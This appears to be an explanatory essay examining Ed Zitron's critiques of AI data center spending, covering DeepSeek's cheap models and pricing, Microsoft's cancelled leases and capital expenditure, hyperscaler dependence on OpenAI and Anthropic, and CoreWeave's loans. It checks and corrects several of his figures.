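# Ed Zitron's critique of AI data center spending: DeepSeek, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Stargate

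## The case for huge spending, and what DeepSeek seemed to show (January 2025)

Ed Zitron is a public relations executive and technology critic. System Crash's *Did a Chinese Startup just Burst the AI Bubble?* credits him as head of the firm EZPR, host of the podcast *Better Offline* and writer of the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*. In early 2025 Zitron argued that demand could not justify the money going into data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), and that some of the companies promising the money did not have it. He based this on four events: the arrival of cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Microsoft's cancellation of data center leases, the stock market filing of the cloud company CoreWeave, and the announcement of Stargate, a data center venture between ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and its partners.

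Most of the spending came from the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. It is classed as capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. The chips are GPUs, mostly made by Nvidia, and they are used both to build models (training) and to run them to answer users (inference). Because both uses take a great deal of electricity, the industry measures the size of a data center in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). By January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

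Models had improved as developers put more computation into training them, so a developer that wanted its next model to lead ordered a larger cluster of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on data about more than 500 systems, finds that the computation used to train the most notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. The largest systems now hold over 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. This is good evidence that progress and computation had risen together, but weaker evidence that a developer with far fewer chips could not have come close to the leading models. Zitron's critique focused on that second claim.

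Zitron calls the mindset behind such spending the "Rot Economy", the pursuit of growth above all else by companies whose valuations assume they will grow forever. In a radio interview, On the Media's *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*, he argued that the technology industry has run out of growth markets and so moves from one trend to the next, first the metaverse and then generative AI.

### The argument of *Deep Impact*

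DeepSeek split off from a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2023. On December 26, 2024, it released V3, a general-purpose model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, which, like OpenAI's o1, is a reasoning model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

In *Deep Impact*, an essay published that same week, Zitron argued that investors had tolerated the spending because they thought good models could not be made more cheaply. He wrote that DeepSeek, a little-known company working with restricted chips, had now matched OpenAI's public models and was selling access at a fraction of the price. He concluded that the investors had been wrong and that the roughly $200 billion the hyperscalers had already spent was unnecessary, because there was a cheaper way and nobody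 had looked for it.

DeepSeek had also let anyone download the models and had published papers explaining its methods, so any cloud company could host a rival to o1. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, no longer had a moat, an advantage that others cannot copy. They would have to cut prices, even though OpenAI, by Zitron's figures, had lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Since older hardware could now produce near-identical models, it would be "a hard sell" for any hyperscaler to defend spending billions of dollars on new GPUs.

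Zitron blamed the waste on incentives. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic never had to economize because they could always raise more money. Someone told to spend $150,000 a month, he wrote, doesn't make every dollar count the way someone living on $1,500 does. He had long held that language models had no path to profit because nobody could make them more efficient, and he now admitted that he had assumed this "incorrectly". He also wrote that he had been wrong to suppose the American companies were constantly looking for savings.

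The weakest step in the argument is concluding that the $200 billion was wasted because cheaper models now exist. Companies ordering chips in 2023 could not have used a method that DeepSeek published in December 2024, and that method did not make their chips useless. Zitron notes that DeepSeek's models run on the same GPUs that already served ChatGPT, so a hyperscaler could adopt the new methods and get more answers out of hardware it already owned.

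He also thought DeepSeek had probably trained partly on the outputs of GPT-4o or Claude. If it did, that supports his argument that AI companies have no moat, since a competitor can copy their models cheaply. But it weakens his argument against the spending, because someone still had to pay for the original models.

### How DeepSeek saved computation

Much of DeepSeek's efficiency came from two techniques. The first is mixture of experts, in which a model holds many separate blocks of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), called experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion, or 5.5%, are active for any one token. The research group Epoch AI explains in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* that one shared expert handles every token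 and the model picks eight more from a pool of 256. This reduces the computation per token, but the hardware still has to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

The other technique saves memory during inference. As a model generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. This key-value cache grows large with long texts. V3 multiplies each token's internal representation *h* by a matrix *W* to get a much shorter vector, *c* = *Wh*, and stores *c* along with a small extra key for the token's position. Two more matrices recover the full keys and values from *c*. Zitron describes this as caching only the information the model believes most important, but it is closer to compressing all the information than to selecting parts of it.

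*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture of experts back to Google's GShard translation system in 2020 and concludes that V3's architecture was not a surprise. Zitron mentions that GPT-4o uses a similar technique, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that its makers could not be bothered to try.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in remarks reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*. He said that costs normally fall about fourfold a year, and he considered V3 about a factor of two worse than the leading American models. By that reckoning, a training cost one eighth of what those models had cost a year earlier would be "on trend". Amodei had an obvious interest in playing down a competitor, but Epoch AI, which does not sell models, reached a similar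 conclusion. Its best guess was that DeepSeek trailed the leading American labs in software efficiency by about six months.

But a comparison by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted, supports Zitron. Meta's Llama 3 405B had taken 30.8 million GPU-hours to train, while V3, which looked like the stronger model, had taken 2.8 million. At least one hyperscaler had therefore used eleven times the computation to train a seemingly weaker model. Some very rich companies were not trying hard enough, although "nobody was trying" is too strong.

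### The prices

Zitron's price comparison for R1 is accurate. DeepSeek (2025) charged $0.55 per million input tokens, the text a customer sends, and $2.19 per million output tokens, the text the model writes. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, so R1 was about 96% cheaper on both.

Zitron's comparison for V3 mistakenly sets DeepSeek's discounted input price against OpenAI's ordinary one. He gave V3's price as $0.07 per million tokens, against $2.50 for GPT-4o. But in the price list that DeepSeek (2024) published with the model, $0.07 is the rate for a "cache hit". Willison explains in *DeepSeek context caching* that when a request repeats text the service has already processed, DeepSeek reuses the stored work and bills the repeated part at a discount. Input that wasn't cached cost $0.27. At the ordinary rates, V3 was about nine times cheaper than GPT-4o on input as well as output.

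In the week of the essay, V3 was cheaper than Zitron's table of prices implied, which helps his case. The lower rates lasted only a few more days, until the new price list took effect on February 8, 2025. Until then, customers paid the previous model's rates, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gives as $0.14 for fresh input and $0.28 for output. TechNode's *DeepSeek-V3 ends promotional pricing, updates API service rates* (2025) describes these rates as a 45-day promotion.

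| Comparison, per million tokens | Input | Output | Times cheaper (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 against o1 | $0.55 against $15 | $2.19 against $60 | 27 / 27 |
| V3 against GPT-4o, as Zitron gave it | $0.07 against $2.50 | $1.10 against $10 | 36 / 9 |
| V3 against GPT-4o, ordinary rate from February 8 | $0.27 against $2.50 | $1.10 against $10 | 9 / 9 |
| V3 against GPT-4o, promotional rate before then | $0.14 against $2.50 | $0.28 against $10 | 18 / 36 |

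The promotion probably also explains the essay's claim that V3 was "53 times cheaper to run". Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output price was $15, which is 53.6 times V3's promotional price of $0.28 but about 14 times its regular price of $1.10. In the podcast version, *What The Hell Is DeepSeek?*, Zitron (2025) used both 53 and "fifteen or more" for V3 in the same episode.

The word "run" matters more to the argument, because the price a seller charges can be quite different from the cost of providing the service. Zitron granted that someone might be subsidizing DeepSeek, and expected the prices of outside hosts to show whether that was so. *On DeepSeek's r1*, a long review of the model, gives an early example. The American company Fireworks was charging $8 per million tokens, more than three times DeepSeek's own output price but less than a seventh of o1's. The same review suggests that R1's real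 price advantage was closer to tenfold, because customers also pay for the tokens it uses for reasoning. But OpenAI billed for o1's hidden reasoning too, as Zitron noted on the podcast, so the adjustment isn't needed.

Epoch AI's analysis weakens Zitron's case more. It judged that most of the price gap between R1 and o1 was probably OpenAI's markup, with DeepSeek selling at close to cost. Zitron held that OpenAI "loses money on every transaction", and it is hard to see how both can be right about o1. If Epoch AI is right, R1 threatened OpenAI's profit margin on o1 but was much weaker evidence that the data centers behind it were too large.

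### The training bill and the MacBook

DeepSeek's most famous number was the $5.58 million it supposedly cost to train V3. Zitron advised treating it with caution. He traced it through two articles in the *South China Morning Post* and a post by an Nvidia engineer, and found no original source.

The $5.576 million estimate comes from DeepSeek's own technical report. The main training run took 2.664 million GPU-hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total, 2.788 million hours, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It states that the estimate leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. Zitron does mention this exclusion, crediting the analyst Ben Thompson.

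Epoch AI checked whether the hours were plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token of text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs could do that in 55 days by running at only about 23% of its rated speed. That rate is plausible, and Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated the cost. It estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost around $1 million more.

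The $5.6 million figure is sound, but it covers only the rent on one successful training run. BGR reported Amodei's estimate that DeepSeek had spent about $1 billion on hardware, though he was working from an unconfirmed rumor of 50,000 chips. His essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, puts the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, perhaps five or ten times the cost of DeepSeek's run. The contrast that alarmed investors, $5.6 million against $200 billion, compared the rent for a single run with the price of data centers that train many models and serve hundreds of millions of people.

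Zitron wrote that a developer he knew had run R1 on a 2021 MacBook Pro. That is wrong if it refers to the full model. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the model's 671 billion parameters take up about 335 gigabytes, and that laptop came with at most 64 gigabytes of memory. *On DeepSeek's r1* describes someone running the full model, compressed about that far, on two of Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chips together. When the owner of a newer MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes asked what would fit, the same person recommended a version with 32 billion parameters.

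That version was one of six small models that DeepSeek released alongside R1. DeepSeek made them by distillation, training existing models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on R1's output. Zitron's developer almost certainly had one of these. On the radio, Zitron more carefully said "versions of R1". The difference between these models and R1 matters because DeepSeek claimed only that the two largest matched o1-mini, a lesser OpenAI model. Nobody had shown a laptop that could do the work of o1, which would have been a real threat to data centers.

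### Would cheaper models mean fewer chips?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to the DeepSeek panic by invoking the Jevons paradox, which became the standard reply. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. A lower price nearly always raises use somewhat, but the paradox occurs only when use grows enough to outweigh the savings. If each answer takes a ninth of the computation, people must ask for more than nine times as many answers before total demand for chips rises.

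Zitron rejected this near the end of *Deep Impact*. He argued that price had never held companies back. AI startups had taken a third of all venture capital in 2024, and anyone could build a prototype on o1 without much money. Few had found a good use for reasoning models at any price, and DeepSeek's did nothing new. He expected little to change, except that the business of selling access to models would eventually collapse. He also told On the Media that if the industry had thought it was worth perhaps $50 billion, it would never have bought GPUs on this scale.

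This answer is reasonable as far as users are concerned, since a product that is no use at $60 may well be no use at $2.19. But it depends on the uses of AI staying roughly what they were in January 2025, and it leaves out the other big customers for chips, the developers. A lab that learns to train today's model for an eighth of the money can keep the savings or spend the same budget on a much better model. If it keeps the savings, it risks falling behind rivals that spend theirs.

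The hyperscalers and the labs kept buying. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on October 29, 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth had been faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, but it slowed before DeepSeek became widely known. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since then, none of them statistically significant. If DeepSeek had persuaded buyers to hold back, growth should have slowed after January 2025, but no clear slowdown is visible.

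Nvidia's accounts support the same conclusion. Its revenue for the quarter to October 25, 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and it forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). By NVIDIA's own breakdown, $107.6 billion of the October quarter's revenue came from data centers. That single quarter's data center revenue is more than half the $200 billion that Zitron thought the hyperscalers had wasted up to January 2025. He had also asked why anyone needed Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation of chips, and by late 2026 the company was shipping its successor, Rubin.

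Zitron's forecast of restraint therefore failed. Nadella's view fared better, since efficiency and demand for chips did rise together. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, while the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. But this is not a clean test of the Jevons paradox, because chip sales don't show how many chips are in use, and companies may have bought them because rivals did or because investors kept funding them, rather than because cheaper answers had brought in more customers.

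None of this shows that the spending is profitable. Nvidia's revenue is an expense for its customers. Its net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter shows that selling GPUs is a superb business, but a hyperscaler profits only if it earns more from the chips over their working life than it paid for the hardware, buildings and power. Orders also rise during a bubble, until it ends. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, one of the two companies that Zitron thought would struggle to raise capital after DeepSeek, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic clearly found the money, but counting chips can't establish whether its own customers will eventually pay enough to cover that spending.

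## Microsoft's cancelled data center leases (February 2025 onward)

Within a month of the DeepSeek panic, Zitron had new evidence. On February 21, 2025, the US brokerage TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft had cancelled leases on "a couple of hundred megawatts" with at least two data center operators. Its analysts had no inside information and relied on channel checks, which means asking a company's suppliers what it is ordering and cancelling. Vlastelica and Purnell (2025) reported in *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* that the analysts suspected Microsoft had more capacity than it needed, but stressed that this was only their interpretation.

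The signed leases were the most binding of the agreements that Microsoft gave up, but they covered much less capacity than the rest.

| Agreement | How binding it is | What TD Cowen reported |
|---|---|---|
| Signed lease | Binding | About 200 megawatts cancelled |
| Statement of qualifications | Sets the terms of a lease but isn't one | Microsoft stopped converting an unknown number into leases |
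| Letter of intent | Often not binding | More than 1 gigawatt allowed to lapse |
| Deal in early or middle negotiation | Not yet binding | Several dropped, each over 100 megawatts |
| Land under contract | Depends on the contract | At least five parcels given up |

Microsoft justified leaving the signed leases by arguing that power delays had breached the contracts, according to Redmondmag's *Analysts Warn of AI Cooling with Microsoft Cancellation of AI Datacenter Leases*. A statement of qualifications is easier to abandon, but TD Cowen said close to 100% of them become leases. Landowners generally treat one as a signal to start construction.

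### The argument of *Power Cut*

About a week later, Zitron complained in *Power Cut* that nearly everyone had missed the biggest number in the report, the gigawatt of capacity covered by the lapsed letters. He reasoned that a large data center takes three to six years to build, so a company orders one for the demand it expects years later. Microsoft could see more of that demand than anyone else because it was OpenAI's largest backer, hosted OpenAI's training, and sold AI services through its Azure cloud and Copilot software. Zitron concluded that if Microsoft was giving up sites, it did not believe generative AI would keep growing.

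Zitron also asked why Microsoft would cancel capacity when it had been reporting since April 2024 that demand exceeded what it could serve. He considered several explanations and raised an objection to each. If Microsoft was waiting for new chips, it would still need buildings to put them in. If it lacked power at some sites, it should have been signing letters of intent for others. If OpenAI was taking its computing elsewhere, Microsoft could still sell OpenAI's models to its own customers and should be building capacity for them.

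Zitron did not claim that Microsoft had stopped building. He mentioned a 324-megawatt project in Atlanta that was apparently going ahead, and a Wisconsin campus where Microsoft had paused only the later phases. He also admitted that the letters of intent were probably the weakest part of his case. But in the same essay he claimed that Microsoft was walking away from "generative AI writ large", which is a much bigger claim than his evidence could support.

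Zitron's main claim was that Microsoft had abandoned expansion equal to "over 14%" of its current capacity. He estimated that capacity at 6 to 7 gigawatts by adding Microsoft's planned growth to a reported 5 gigawatts in April 2024. The abandoned expansion he counted was one gigawatt, which is 14% of seven and 17% of six, so his arithmetic is right. But that gigawatt consists entirely of letters of intent. The signed leases come to about 3% of the same base. Counting the dropped deals and the land would raise the total, as Zitron pointed out, though nobody outside Microsoft knew by how much. The percentage also compares sites that might have opened years later with buildings already in use, so it can't show how much Microsoft's growth would slow.

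Zitron also misread TD Cowen's statement that the pullback indicated "the loss of a major demand signal". The analysts meant that Microsoft had been planning for demand from OpenAI that had since gone away, but he took them to mean that Microsoft needed no more data centers. In a passage that Redmondmag quotes, the analysts explain that Microsoft had rented so heavily in 2023 and early 2024 because its forecast included extra work for OpenAI. Without that work, it probably had too much capacity, especially at sites that couldn't easily serve ordinary cloud customers. Zitron saw the connection with OpenAI too, but treated it as a sign of doubt about the whole technology.

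### Other explanations for the pullback

In a second note on February 24, TD Cowen narrowed its interpretation, attributing the pullback to OpenAI's shift toward other suppliers, including Oracle, and calling the effect "net neutral for third-party data center demand". If that was right, the cancellations reflected a change of tenant and were little evidence of how much computing the industry wanted. Microsoft said the same day that its plan to spend over $80 billion in the fiscal year to June 2025 was on track. This was weaker evidence against Zitron than it sounded, because a company can keep to its current budget while giving up sites it would have needed several years later.

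A third note, in March, supports Zitron's view of Microsoft but not his view of the industry. Babu and Lamba (2025), in *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, reported that TD Cowen now estimated Microsoft had abandoned 2 gigawatts of projects over six months. The analysts blamed an oversupply relative to Microsoft's current forecast, caused mainly by its decision not to support more of OpenAI's training. They also found that Google was taking up the abandoned capacity abroad and Meta was doing so in the US. Zitron had argued that other hyperscalers mattered less because they were less exposed to generative AI, but by his own figures Meta was the second-largest buyer of Nvidia's chips.

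In April, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a more detailed account, *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025). The firm said that the 2 gigawatts covered only non-binding letters of intent, and that Microsoft still had about 5 gigawatts under binding leases, due to start operating between 2025 and 2028. It estimated that Microsoft had accounted for more than 60% of newly leased capacity from the start of 2023 to mid-2024. Microsoft had also signed letters of intent across the market, which kept sites away from its rivals but left it with many more reservations than it might need, and so many it could drop.

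Some of what Patel and colleagues found was worse for Microsoft than anything in *Power Cut*. Microsoft had walked away from significantly more than 2 gigawatts of capacity, stopped signing new leases entirely, and frozen construction on 1.5 gigawatts of its own data centers, which it had planned to open in 2025 and 2026. They had told clients about the lease exits on December 17, 2024, nine days before DeepSeek released V3, so the retreat did not begin as a response to DeepSeek.

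### What Microsoft did next

Zitron had said that a cut in a hyperscaler's capital expenditure would be a sign that the boom was collapsing. Microsoft's spending instead rose from $34.9 billion in the quarter to September 2025 (Converge Digest) to $45.2 billion a year later (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). It dipped once, to $31.9 billion in early 2026, which Microsoft attributed to the timing of construction and leases.

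| Period | Including finance leases | Cash paid for property and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 (to June 2025) | about $88 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Fiscal 2026 (to June 2026) | about $145 billion | $115.9 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $45.2 billion | $39.4 billion |

Accounting rules treat a finance lease much like a purchase, so Microsoft counts the lease's full value as capital expenditure when it begins. Including these leases, Microsoft spent more than the $80 billion it had planned for fiscal 2025, and its spending rose about 65% the following year. Its rivals were also spending more. *The AI Demand Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) puts Amazon's capital expenditure at $131.8 billion in 2025 and its plan for 2026 at $220 billion.

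These totals are an imperfect guide to how much Microsoft was building. In April 2026 it planned to spend about $190 billion over the calendar year, but roughly $25 billion of that was due to higher component prices. In July, Microsoft (2026) lowered the figure to about $175 billion without changing its plans, because it now assumed that its data centers would last 25 years instead of 15. That turned many future finance leases into operating leases, which don't count as capital expenditure. By October the forecast was about $170 billion (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). Spending in the September quarter was also below Microsoft's forecast of more than $50 billion, partly because outside providers delivered computing capacity late, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

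Microsoft's reported shortages are harder to reconcile with *Power Cut*. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, had expected them to ease in fiscal 2026, but in October 2025 she said, "We know we're behind" (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). She also said that in the past few years Microsoft had been "short the space or the power" for its chips, rather than really short of chips (CRN Asia, *Microsoft Q1 earnings*), although it had been giving up both space and power a year earlier.

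The lapsed letters probably didn't cause that shortage, since Patel and colleagues expected the leasing freeze to affect capacity only from 2027. The 1.5 gigawatts of paused construction is a more likely cause, because Microsoft had planned to open those sites in 2025 and 2026.

By then Microsoft was leasing again. Its spending in the September 2025 quarter included $11.1 billion of finance leases for large sites. In March 2026, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft was taking on a Texas data center project that OpenAI hadn't wanted. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity, as much as the letters at the center of Zitron's essay had covered.

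Zitron was right not to accept on trust a cloud company's claim that demand exceeds supply, because the company has an obvious interest in making it. Revenue is better evidence, and Azure brought in $33.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter, 48% more than a year before. Microsoft may have doubted in early 2025 that it would need the sites. If so, it misjudged demand despite its unusually good view of the market, and Zitron's argument depended on that judgment being right.

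### From missing demand to two customers

By 2026 it was no longer plausible that nobody wanted the chips, and Zitron's argument shifted to who was paying for them. That spring, *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie* attributed the capacity shortage to the time it takes to build data centers and to demand from two customers that hyperscalers were subsidizing, OpenAI and Anthropic. Zitron also reinterpreted Microsoft's retreat, now arguing that its CFO, Amy Hood, had cleverly let Oracle take on the risk of building for OpenAI.

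In *The AI Demand Bubble*, published in August, he supported this with estimates from bank analysts. Wells Fargo expected the two labs to provide 74% of Microsoft's AI revenue by the end of fiscal 2027. It estimated their share of all Azure revenue at 23% in fiscal 2026, rising to 35% the next year. Zitron gave similar figures for Amazon and Google. He argued that their cloud businesses appeared to be booming only because two unprofitable companies were buying so much computing, partly with the hyperscalers' own money. Amazon alone had invested $50 billion in OpenAI. Zitron calculated that the three hyperscalers had invested $77 billion in the two labs.

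Microsoft responded that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from customers other than frontier labs. Zitron objected that "cloud" includes Microsoft 365 subscriptions and part of LinkedIn, and concluded that the figure "doesn't tell us anything". His objection is fair, but the figure can be used to estimate the labs' share of Azure revenue. Cloud revenue was $214 billion, so the labs paid a little over $21 billion. Azure's revenue was about $100 billion, so the labs accounted for a little over a fifth of it. That is close to Wells Fargo's estimate, which suggests Microsoft and Zitron were describing roughly the same sum as a share of different totals.

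Citing Bloomberg, Zitron (2026) puts Microsoft's AI revenue for fiscal 2026 at around $34 billion, of which $24.1 billion, or 71%, came from OpenAI (*The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, December 1). Microsoft was growing more dependent on OpenAI, which accounted for about $10 billion in the September quarter, up from an average of $6 billion a quarter over the previous year.

Hyperscalers are only partly paying themselves when they invest in AI labs. Their investments come back as cloud revenue, some of which would not exist otherwise. But the estimates Zitron cites imply that the labs will spend around $197 billion on computing from the three companies in fiscal 2027 alone, far more than the $77 billion the hyperscalers have invested in total. The rest has to come from the labs' customers, other investors or borrowing.

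*The Rot-Bomb Bubble* also covers commitments not counted as capital expenditure. Zitron cites more than $3 trillion in commitments that do not appear on the large AI companies' balance sheets, a figure from the Federal Reserve's November 2026 Financial Stability Report. About $1 trillion is for leases that haven't begun, and the rest is for purchase contracts and guarantees. He then adds what Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay, for a total of about $4.6 trillion. That total can count the same data center twice, once when Microsoft promises rent to a landlord and again when OpenAI promises to pay Microsoft for using the building. The risk is still real, because Microsoft would owe the rent even if OpenAI stopped paying.

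In *Hyperscale Normalization*, Zitron (2026) borrows an idea from the filmmaker Adam Curtis to explain why investors accept this. He suggests that the technology industry and the markets now "manage" situations to keep a simple story going, without fixing what is wrong. That may describe some investors well, but he could say it just as easily if the spending turned out to be sensible.

### How busy chips can lose money

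A chip can be in constant use and still lose money, so full data centers don't refute Zitron's new argument. Suppose a cloud company buys a server for $300,000 and spreads the cost over five years, at $60,000 a year. Power, the building and staff cost another $25,000 a year. If a customer rents the server around the clock for $75,000 a year, the company loses $10,000 a year. If better chips make the server obsolete after four years, the hardware cost rises to $75,000 a year and the loss to $25,000.

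A large customer paying a low price can fill a data center without covering its cost. In *Power Cut*, Zitron wrote that OpenAI received a 75% discount from Azure. Shortages can hide the problem for a while, since customers who can't get new chips will pay well for old ones. DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that old chips will lose this extra value when supply catches up. It also reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet could together book more than $680 billion of depreciation, the yearly charge for aging assets, over four years.

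Microsoft as a whole is very profitable. The division that included Azure had an operating margin of 41% after depreciation in the June 2026 quarter, roughly the same as a year earlier. But the division also sold older and more profitable products, so its margin doesn't show whether the AI part makes money.

Zitron's payback calculation is too harsh. He compares Microsoft's expected capital expenditure for fiscal 2027, about $186 billion, with $18.7 billion of AI revenue from customers other than the two labs, and finds that payback would take a decade even if those services cost nothing to run. This sets the cost of all the capacity Microsoft is building against those customers' revenue, including what it builds for OpenAI and for ordinary cloud computing. If the labs provide 74% of AI revenue, the total is about $72 billion, and the same spending equals roughly two and a half years of revenue.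 The chips could plausibly last that long, but the figure excludes running costs, so it doesn't prove the investment will pay off. Zitron's estimates of what the whole industry needs also vary, from $3 trillion of new revenue by the end of 2030 in *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie* to at least $2 trillion in Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Losing*.

The best reply to Zitron is that OpenAI and Anthropic buy computing largely to serve other people, so demand can be broad even if it comes through two big customers. Jon Bateman made a version of this point when he interviewed Zitron for the Carnegie Endowment, noting that hundreds of millions of people use these tools and some of them pay. Zitron had complained earlier in the interview that the labs don't break down their revenue by customer, so outsiders can't tell who is paying. *Concentration Risk*, in his newsletter Where's Your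 Ed At, cites data from the fintech firm Ramp showing that 1% of the labs' business customers provide 80% of their revenue from businesses. Zitron adds that these customers are disproportionately AI startups funded by venture capital. If so, part of the final demand also depends on investors, though the figure leaves out consumers who pay for ChatGPT themselves.

Other customers besides the labs also contributed to Azure's growth. Zitron calculates that the labs supplied 40% or more of it in fiscal 2026. At 40%, everyone else added about $17 billion, and Azure without the labs would have grown by around 29%. Both figures would be lower if the labs' share was higher. Some of the other customers' spending also went on services unrelated to AI, but paid use of Microsoft's own AI is rising. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers paying by usage grew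 by more than 75% in the September 2026 quarter.

Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts provides evidence for both sides. It grew by 84% in the year to June 2026, to $678 billion, but by only 25% excluding OpenAI. OpenAI therefore accounts for at least $217 billion of the backlog, or about a third. But from April to June 2026, all the growth came from customers other than frontier labs.

In July 2026 an analyst asked Hood how Microsoft would cope if the industry had overbuilt. She replied that most of the spending now goes on chips, which Microsoft orders much later than buildings, so it can slow down if demand weakens. By the September quarter these short-lived assets made up about three-quarters of capital expenditure. Ordering late protects Microsoft from buying chips for customers who never arrive, but it can't recover the money already spent on chips for OpenAI, which lose value much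 faster than the buildings.

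## CoreWeave's debt and stock market listing (March 2025 onward)

Microsoft rents GPUs from other companies as well as buying its own. In March 2025 one of these suppliers, CoreWeave, was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to file an S-1, which discloses a company's finances and risks to US investors. The filing showed outsiders in detail what a company could earn by renting out AI chips and how much it had to borrow to do so.

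CoreWeave began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and moved into AI after ChatGPT appeared. Usually, a customer first signs a contract for a certain amount of computing. CoreWeave then borrows money to buy GPUs from Nvidia, using the contract and the GPUs as security. It installs the GPUs, mostly in data centers it leases, and rents them to the customer. The customer's payments go toward the loan, and CoreWeave keeps what is left.

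According to CoreWeave's final *Prospectus*, revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024. By the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of active power (capacity already running). It had 1.3 gigawatts of contracted power, which also includes capacity that suppliers had agreed to provide but might not have built yet.

### The argument of *CoreWeave Is A Time Bomb*

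In *CoreWeave Is A Time Bomb*, Zitron began by pointing out that Microsoft had provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Together, Microsoft and a second customer, which he took to be Nvidia, had provided 77%. All other customers had paid about $440 million. Zitron reasoned that if a company with so many GPUs earned so little outside two big contracts, then either renting out GPUs was unprofitable or few companies wanted AI computing. Microsoft was giving up data center leases at the time, and the *Financial Times* had reported that it was also dropping some of CoreWeave's services, which CoreWeave denied.

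Zitron also thought CoreWeave could not repay its debt of about $8 billion, let alone fund what it had promised to build. The website Next Platform had estimated that the first 360 megawatts cost about $15 billion. At that rate the remaining 940 megawatts would cost about $39 billion, the figure Zitron gave. CoreWeave had $1.4 billion in cash and could draw another $4.4 billion from existing loans.

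Finally, Zitron argued that much of this construction depended on Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that had left bankruptcy in January 2024. Core Scientific earned only $24.3 million in 2024 from hosting AI and similar computing, all of it from CoreWeave. Zitron wrote of CoreWeave that it was "unclear how this company will last the next six months", or until September 2025.

### What the two loans cost

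Most of the debt came from two delayed draw term loans, which let a borrower draw money in stages up to an agreed limit. Blackstone and the hedge fund Magnetar led both. CoreWeave had drawn all $2.3 billion of the first and repaid $288 million, leaving about $2 billion due by March 2028. It had drawn $3.8 billion of the second, half the limit, and had five years to repay each amount it drew.

Zitron estimated that CoreWeave's annual interest was "at least" $892 million on the first loan and $760 million on the second. Both figures are far too high. Interest at 14.11% on $2 billion is $282 million, and 10.53% on $3.8 billion is $400 million. CoreWeave's net interest expense on all its debt was only $149 million in the last quarter of 2024, or about $600 million a year.

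The error comes from confusing interest with principal, the amount borrowed. Spreading $3.8 billion over five years gives exactly $760 million a year, so his figure for the second loan is all principal. His figure for the first loan is very close to principal and interest combined.

| Per year, at the start of repayment | First loan | Second loan |
|---|---|---|
| Amount owed | about $2.0 billion | $3.8 billion |
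| Interest | $282 million | $400 million |
| Principal, in equal installments | $615 million (over 13 quarters) | $760 million (over 5 years) |
| Debt service (interest plus principal) | $897 million | $1,160 million |
| What Zitron listed as interest | $892 million | $760 million |

Debt service on the two loans therefore comes to about $2.06 billion a year. Zitron's summary warned of payments that could exceed $2 billion, so his total is roughly right, though he mislabeled it. If CoreWeave drew the rest of the second loan, annual debt service would rise to about $3.2 billion, then fall as the company paid off principal.

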